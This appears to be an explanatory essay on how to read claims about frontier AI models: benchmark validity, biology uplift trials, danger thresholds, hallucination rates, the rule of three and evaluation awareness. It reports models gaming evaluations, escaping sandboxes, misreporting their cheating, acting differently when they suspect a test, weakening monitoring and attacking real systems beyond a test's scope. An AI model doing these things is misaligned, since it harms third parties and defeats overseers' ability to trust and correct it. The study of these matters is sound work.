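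The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves two out of a hundred different tasks and never solves the rest would also average 2%, but more attempts would not improve its results. Somebody also has to recognise the one success among the failures. A programmer can automatically check a hundred versions of a program in minutes, but someone growing cells may need days to learn that one attempt has failed.

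A claim that a model "can do" a job may be true long before the model is reliable enough for anyone to safely leave the job to it. A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will complete ten such tasks in a row only about 35% of the time.

### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

Public claims are usually about a broad ability, such as reasoning or medical knowledge, that nobody can measure directly. Researchers instead use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K uses word problems from school mathematics to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence about the broad ability and not just about performance on the tasks.

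*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well researchers had dealt with this problem. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from leading conferences found 2,189 matches, which a language model narrowed to 522. A team of 29 experts then examined those and kept 445, each of which presents a benchmark for language models.

| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
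|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% (of these definitions, 47.8% were contested) |
| Complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Nearly half the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested. Convenience was part of the reason, as researchers relied entirely on material that was easy to get in 12.3% of cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

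The low figure for statistical tests matters to anyone who quotes a ranking. If one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and another gets 55, the uncertainty in the difference is about 7 points, assuming the two results are independent, so the second model could easily be as good as the first. Changing the test software can also reverse a ranking. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software for newer models, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a newspaper reporting either pair of scores could have said that one model was better.

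The review's percentages are less exact than their decimals suggest. Second reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first reviewers was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The papers date from 2024 or earlier and come from academic conferences, so they are weak evidence about the private tests that developers now use for dangerous capabilities.

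### Biology questions and a real laboratory

Those private tests matter most in biology, where the worrying claim is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Models do well on written tests. On the UK AI Security Institute's private set of more than 280 biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than they did. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

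Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in an actual laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers removed. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks were modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the central three.

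Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to support the claim that "AI does not help novices in the laboratory". The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

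The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is probably the most useful number for a public claim, because those models are unlikely to have helped more than that.

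One explanation for why such strong test results translated into so little is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Models frequently gave people in the trial incorrect sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn from a video than from a description. A year later, Anthropic similarly found that users who did not know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to miss its mistakes.

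The novices may also have been poor at elicitation. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But heavier users were no more successful at cell culture, which counts against the idea that the others just needed to use the models more. In the UK AI Security Institute's own studies, by contrast, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because people chose how much to use the models, and the keenest may have done better anyway.

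The institute also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. This finding and the trial's can both be true, because people who can write a plan may be unable to carry it out. A claim that AI "helps novices with virology" should therefore specify whether it helps them write plans or carry them out. It should also give a date, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst case.

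### How developers argue that a model is below a danger threshold

A developer that releases a model every couple of months cannot run an eight-week trial each time, but it still has to decide how dangerous each model is. Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

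The simplest argument that a model is below a threshold uses an easy test. If making a weapon requires a certain skill, and a model lacks that skill even with good elicitation, the model cannot supply everything the weapon requires. Passing the same test proves little, because the weapon also requires many other things. This argument stops working once models pass the easy tests. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model had reached the top of many tests. It adds that the version of the policy adopted in February puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

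Developers then have to rely more on expert judgement. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists try to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's. No specialist gave a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. The specialists found that the model rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as figures and was too optimistic about its plans until somebody challenged it. Anthropic concluded that a model cannot replace an expert if only an expert would catch its mistakes, and that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2.

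The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is limited in places. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Because the three disagreed so much, it is hard to know how a fourth would have rated the model.

Another exercise points partly the other way. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell plans by teams with plant-disease specialists from plans by teams with general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely made up for their lack of expertise in this case, which is close to what the CB-2 threshold is about. However, these specialists were not the world-leading kind that the threshold refers to, and protecting a crop is a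 different task from building a weapon.

The argument for Claude Opus 5.5 is mostly a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports in the newer model's *System Card* (2026) that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is an efficient way to assess a new model, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the later one.

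### "No evidence", "cannot rule out" and "ruled out"

Readers often treat these phrases as more or less interchangeable, although each needs different evidence.

| What a developer writes | What the developer needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that it can do X." | A search of some kind. | Almost everything, unless the developer explains how thorough the search was. |
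| "We cannot rule out that it can do X." | Results that a model able to do X could also have produced. | Whether it can do X. The phrase does not mean that it probably can. |
| "We have ruled out that it can do X." | Good elicitation, and a clear failure at something X requires. | Mistakes about what X requires, and the effect of later tools or training. |

In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. The value of this "no evidence" claim depends on the tests behind it. In 2025, Anthropic was "unable to rule out" that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that called for stricter safeguards, according to a summary of that model's *System card*, and released it with those safeguards. Failing to rule out the danger was enough reason to apply them, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

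Anthropic also avoids a definite answer in its current wording for CB-1. It "conservatively" treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, and writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold. This commits the company to certain protections without claiming that the models have those capabilities. A critic who writes that Anthropic "admits its AI can help amateurs build bioweapons" is misreporting a precaution as an admission. But if a defender writes that nobody has shown any such ability, that omits test results in which Mythos 5.1 exceeded the company's own marks for notable ability on two long virology tasks and on the Virology Capabilities Test.

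The CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 is much closer to "ruled out". Anthropic writes that it has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold, but adds that this rests on its own estimate of the model's weaknesses. It was less sure about the earlier Claude Mythos 5. That model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, also concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but described the judgement as much less clear than for previous models. Reporting only that both models were "below the threshold" omits this difference in confidence.

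### Whether such tests would catch a sudden jump

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but doubts the method. The results improved modestly, as they had for earlier models. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have made Anthropic decide differently.

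A series of small improvements can add up to a large one. Ten improvements of 5% each compound to about 63%. In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5. It then compared Mythos 5.1 with both of them, and Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Each comparison could be fair even if the newest model is much more capable than the last one that anyone assessed on its own.

The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company documents, records that CB-2 used to be about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. This seems harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Claims that two models are "below CB-2"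 may therefore not mean quite the same thing if the assessments used different versions of the policy.

Mowshowitz's larger worry is that somebody will find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and that the tests will not reveal this in advance. Anthropic partly addresses this by testing several versions of a model during training and considering the trend as well as the final result, which gives it some chance of noticing a jump in capabilities during training. This would not help if the jump came after release, from a better scaffold or from users who had learned how to work with the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility of capabilities changing suddenly with scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

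Setting a number in advance would make these judgements easier to check, though it would not end the arguments. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times. Given that estimate, a developer could honestly write that it had not observed a doubling, but it would need better evidence to write that none had occurred.

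### What outsiders can check

System cards vary widely in how much they disclose. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's enormous ones. But even a long card can leave out what a reader needs to judge its conclusion. Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6, but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process behind such decisions was "breaking down". An unreliable process can still produce a correct decision, particularly if it has been used only on fairly easy cases.

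Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5. Maier finds the page clear and specific, and appreciates that it compares the model with Anthropic's previous one instead of a weak competitor. But Anthropic produced the figures for both models, and Maier argues that nobody outside the company can check them.

Outside testing helps if readers know what the testers were asked to do. Anthropic writes that external testing of Opus 5.5 was "consistent with" its judgement on AI research. METR (2026) did this sort of testing, with five tasks and ten business days of access to the model, and did not cover biology. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic can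 therefore accurately write "METR's results were consistent with our conclusion", but not "METR confirmed that the model is below the threshold".

The UK AI Security Institute provides a broader check, having studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. It uses private questions that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and has had people carry out some of the AI-written laboratory plans to see whether they work. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, as one would expect given how much a better scaffold raised the scores in its own tests.

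The institute's report is strong evidence that capabilities were rising quickly across the industry up to October 2025. It is much less useful for checking a claim about a particular model, because it combines results and deliberately avoids comparing models or developers. Neither a company nor its critics can cite the report as proof of how safe or dangerous the company's newest product is.

### The model and the product

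Capability claims should also distinguish a model from the system built around it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal from Fable therefore doesn't show that the underlying model is unable to help.

Safeguards can change after a system card comes out, so a statement about what a product refuses needs a date, even if the product's name has stayed the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

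A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests also needs some measure of how hard people tried to get past the refusals. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, using methods that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert about ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A developer could fairly call that a large improvement, but neither result would justify writing that the product "cannot" give dangerous answers.

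## Judging claims about how a model fails

Some failures are common enough to measure. If the imaginary legal model invents a court case in 3 of 100 answers, its developer can run a few thousand questions and report a rate. Other failures are so rare, or so dependent on the situation, that the developer may never see one in testing. It then has only tests in which nothing went wrong, and has to work out what they could have missed. Public statements seldom separate the two cases, so "our model rarely does this" can mean that somebody measured a low rate, or only that nobody has seen the failure happen.

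### How often a model guesses

A model commonly fails by giving a wrong answer when it could have answered "I don't know." The independent firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It published the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

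| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misquote. Each rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

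The test supports the claim that when Astra did not know an answer, it guessed about three times in five. The 59% figure excludes correct answers, so "Astra hallucinates 59% of the time" is false.

A model with a high rate can give fewer wrong answers than one with a low rate. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the other ten, it gives about 6 wrong answers. A model that gets only 40 right and guesses on 11% of the other sixty gives about 7. Anyone choosing between them needs to know both the rate and the number of correct answers, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0% and be useless.

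The settings also differed a little. Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort, which allows the most computing per answer, and Carbon ran at high effort. That is unlikely to explain the gap between 59% and 4%. But the questions are the firm's own, and a lawyer who wants to know how often Opus 5.5 invents court cases would have to test it on court cases.

### What a clean run of tests allows

A developer that sees no failures can still work out how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose the model fails in a share p of uses. If n trials are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

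(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

A run of 300 trials without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that is up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for a short question that a program can mark, but not for a task that takes an agent several hours.

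The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. A critic who writes that 300 clean trials show the model failing 1% of the time overclaims as much as a developer who writes that it never fails, since nobody has measured either rate. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, so it matters a good deal whether the developer dismissed a failure as a glitch and left it out.

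The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. A developer can reach 300 trials by running thirty prompts ten times each. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information, and the bound is about 10%, the same as for thirty trials.

### Failures that depend on the situation

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The legal model might fail whenever a contract contains contradictory dates, say in one use out of 10,000. At a million uses a day, it would fail about a hundred times daily, but 300 tests drawn at random from real use would have only about a 3% chance of including such a contract. If the testers wrote all the prompts themselves and none thought of contradictory dates, even a million tests without a failure would provide no evidence about how the model handles those contracts.

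Evaluation coverage is the share of relevant uses and conditions that a set of evaluations represents. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require a list of all the conditions in which the model will be used. A developer can at least describe the conditions it tested, and a bound on the failure rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000", means little without that description.

Tests designed to provoke failures lead people to overestimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 came from a scenario that Anthropic had built to tempt the model, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in office work.

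Dividing failures by the number of records can also make a model look safer than it is, if many of the records come from situations where it could not have failed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and found four such incidents. But a first pass for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of those transcripts, and a model without internet access could not have failed in this way.

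### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it may be in a test. It can appear in the text the model writes or only in the model's internals. Researchers worry about it because a model's behavior in a test is supposed to be a sample of its behavior elsewhere. If evaluation awareness causes the model to behave well, the sample is biased, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

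The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A run counts towards the 96% whether the model was sure it was being evaluated or raised the possibility and dismissed it. The figure also comes from one kind of test on one version of the model, so it is not the share of all Anthropic's tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised as tests.

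Still, one can ask how bad things could be. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model like this and all of them are clean. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 960 of them, only 40 went unsuspected. A very cautious reader would throw the 960 away and calculate the bound for unsuspected conditions from the remaining 40:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

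The bound is now about 7%, more than twenty times higher, although the test results have not changed. (The shortcut 3/n gives 7.5% because it is less exact when n is small.) At a million unsuspected uses a day, the tests would be consistent with about 70,000 failures, not the 3,000 they had seemed to allow.

This is the worst case because it treats the 960 suspected tests as worthless. They would be worthless only if suspicion prevented every failure that would otherwise have occurred.

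### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. An invariant model could suspect every test, and its results would still be good evidence.

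A small experiment suggests that models differ a lot in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

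peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and had picked the line that seemed most likely to show an effect. Being told outright about a test is also different from suspecting one. But the two ratios can show how much depends on the size of the effect. If suspicion cuts failures to about a fifth, as the line did for Fable 5.2, a clean suspected test is worth about a fifth of a clean unsuspected one. The 1,000 tests then count as 40 + 960/5 = 232, and the bound for unsuspected conditions is 3/232, or about 1.3%. If suspicion has as little effect as the line had on Fable 5.1, they count as about 930, and the bound stays close to 0.3%.

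A developer can therefore learn more by measuring how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior than by counting how often that suspicion occurs. cheema complains that Anthropic has mostly counted. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

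The 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Still, the scale's wording implies that awareness affected what Mythos 5.2 did in more than two-fifths of the transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and obtained the encrypted answers, so awareness made that test's scores too high. A more serious incident occurred in an AISI cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected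 real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

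Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly takes a test for a simulation may make the same mistake about a customer's network. The rule is deliberately one-sided, since a model's suspicion that nothing is real is still a reason to discount its good behaviour.

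Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the reason is unsettled. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from the models' awareness of being tested. Either explanation would produce the same test results. To tell them apart, researchers have to change how strongly the models suspect a test, by making tests more realistic or by suppressing the relevant activations, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Jacobian lens.

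### What "low" risk means for Mythos 5.2

The same question applies to Anthropic's main published result on how Mythos 5.2 behaves. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

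Kovacs (2026) also put the result in a headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, without naming the comparison model. Mythos 5 had a rate more than twelve times as high, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Compared with Opus 5.5, "about the same" is the safer description, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish a gap between 3.1% and 3.3% from chance.

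The 3.1% rate doesn't predict how often the model will do this for customers either. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, which should push the rate up. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which may have pushed the rate down, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anyone who quotes the 3.1% ought to mention the suspicion alongside it.

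Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as "low". This rating is a judgement about the chance of serious harm and does not correspond directly to any failure rate. Anthropic explained the reasoning behind such ratings in its August 2026 risk report, which separates two kinds of hidden misalignment. Anthropic considers severe misalignment across most situations "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from either kind.

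Anthropic gives four grounds for calling hidden misalignment "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their conduct. It thinks two of these make hidden misalignment unlikely and the other two make it only somewhat unlikely. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. At least two of these may share one, because Anthropic's knowledge of its earlier models comes partly from tests, and those models could also have suspected they were being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

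A rating can also change because a company becomes more or less certain. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it changed its rating from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty, so "The models became more dangerous" would be a poor summary.

The rating has some outside support, but it is limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the August argument in their 2026 paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. For Mythos 5.2 itself, Mowshowitz "tentatively" agrees that the risk remains low but complains, as with CB-2, that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

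### What written reasoning reveals

Leading models usually write out some reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. People who make claims about failure modes rely heavily on it, because a developer that can read a model's plans needs to guess much less. But the chain of thought is also model output, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

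AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is a good test of how much we can learn from a claim about how a model fails. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following certain rules. AISI counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating, without assuming the model intended to deceive. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

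Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly do so more often. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model misses some attempts. For example, if a reviewer caught 80% of attempts and flagged 12% of runs, the true rate would be 15%.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts. They described them as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Models also often wrote nothing about cheating before they did it. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes to each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered in writing whether something would be cheating, and then did it anyway.

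An incriminating passage in a model's output is good evidence of a failure, but a blameless one is only weak evidence that there was none. The reasons a model gives also need checking. Mythos 5, for example, gave invalid arguments about simulated people. Saying that the model believed it was in a simulation takes those arguments at face value, when the evaluators know only that it wrote this.

AISI words its claim about its published scores carefully. Its staff review transcripts by hand, and it reports that "to the best of our knowledge" no model got a result by cheating without being caught. The qualifier is necessary because the staff would not know about cheating that their review missed. In contrast, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

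Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 7,419 × 8,326, so anyone who sees the paper sees most of the work. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems any earlier model had solved. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition problems may not resemble the planning an agent does. Even so, models evidently need to write out their reasoning for a smaller range of tasks than before.

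Models can also write differently depending on who is reading. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. In an AISI test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind accepts that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, meaning that monitors are less able to catch it misbehaving.

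*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, so it would be an underclaim to say that written reasoning is worthless as evidence.

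### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (the guessing figures are for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra). That week The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve the model's performance, and that it may also have made the model's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) covered the dispute, which mixed several different claims.

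| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. | OpenAI reports this itself. |
| It writes out its reasoning less often. | OpenAI agrees, and says that it did not intend this. |
| A new technique made its reasoning less transparent. | The Information reported that this may be so. OpenAI disputes the report. |
| Its reasoning has moved into a hidden layer that nobody can read. | Researchers worry about this happening over time. OpenAI says it is not the case with Astra. |
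| It has successfully tampered with its written reasoning. | METR found no evidence of this. |

The claim about a hidden layer is hard to judge because every language model does some of its work in activations that never appear as text. The question is how much a model can do there before it has to write something down. AISI's mathematics result, which came from outside OpenAI, shows that Astra can do far more without writing than its predecessors could. It doesn't show whether OpenAI used the technique that The Information described. Settling that would require details of the model's design and training that OpenAI controls.

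Whether OpenAI intended the change matters for assigning blame, but an accidental loss of information is as much of a problem as a deliberate one for anyone deciding how far to trust a clean record of Astra's reasoning.

The word "unknowable" in Mills's headline goes well beyond the evidence, which is that people learn less than before from what the model writes. They still have its actions, its test results and, to some extent, its internals. Mills also concludes that AI is "getting sneakier", which implies an aim that writing less doesn't demonstrate by itself. There is some more worrying evidence, since OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but the written reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

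Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in September that models' reasoning would keep getting harder to monitor. Three months later, AISI had seen no sign of the trend reversing on its own.

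## How well developers have predicted their models

In September, Pachocki predicted that models' reasoning would keep getting harder to monitor, and by December anybody could check that prediction. Most claims to understand a model are much harder to check for outsiders, who cannot inspect a closed model or repeat its developer's private tests. But outsiders can compare what a developer wrote before a release with what happened afterwards, so prediction is the easiest level of understanding for them to assess.

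### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters have used the Brier score since the 1950s to grade forecasts that come with a probability:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose two developers each make the same five forecasts about a new version of the imaginary legal model.

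| Forecast | Confident developer | Cautious developer | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training error lands within 1% of the expected value. | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| It beats the old version at contract law. | 95% | 80% | Yes |
| It invents fewer court cases than the old version. | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| Users find no new kind of failure in the first month. | 95% | 40% | No |
| Nobody gets past its filters in the first month. | 95% | 30% | No |

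The confident developer scores (3 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²)/5 ≈ 0.36, and the cautious one scores (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²)/5 ≈ 0.08. Answering 50% every time, which is roughly equivalent to claiming that "nobody can predict these models", would have scored 0.25. That is better than the confident developer's score but much worse than the cautious developer's, so the score penalises underclaims as well as overclaims. If the last two forecasts had come true, the confident developer would have done far better than the cautious one, scoring 0.0025 against about 0.20.

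Forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading what they believe. If an event has a true chance q, the expected score for a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the first is smallest when p = q.

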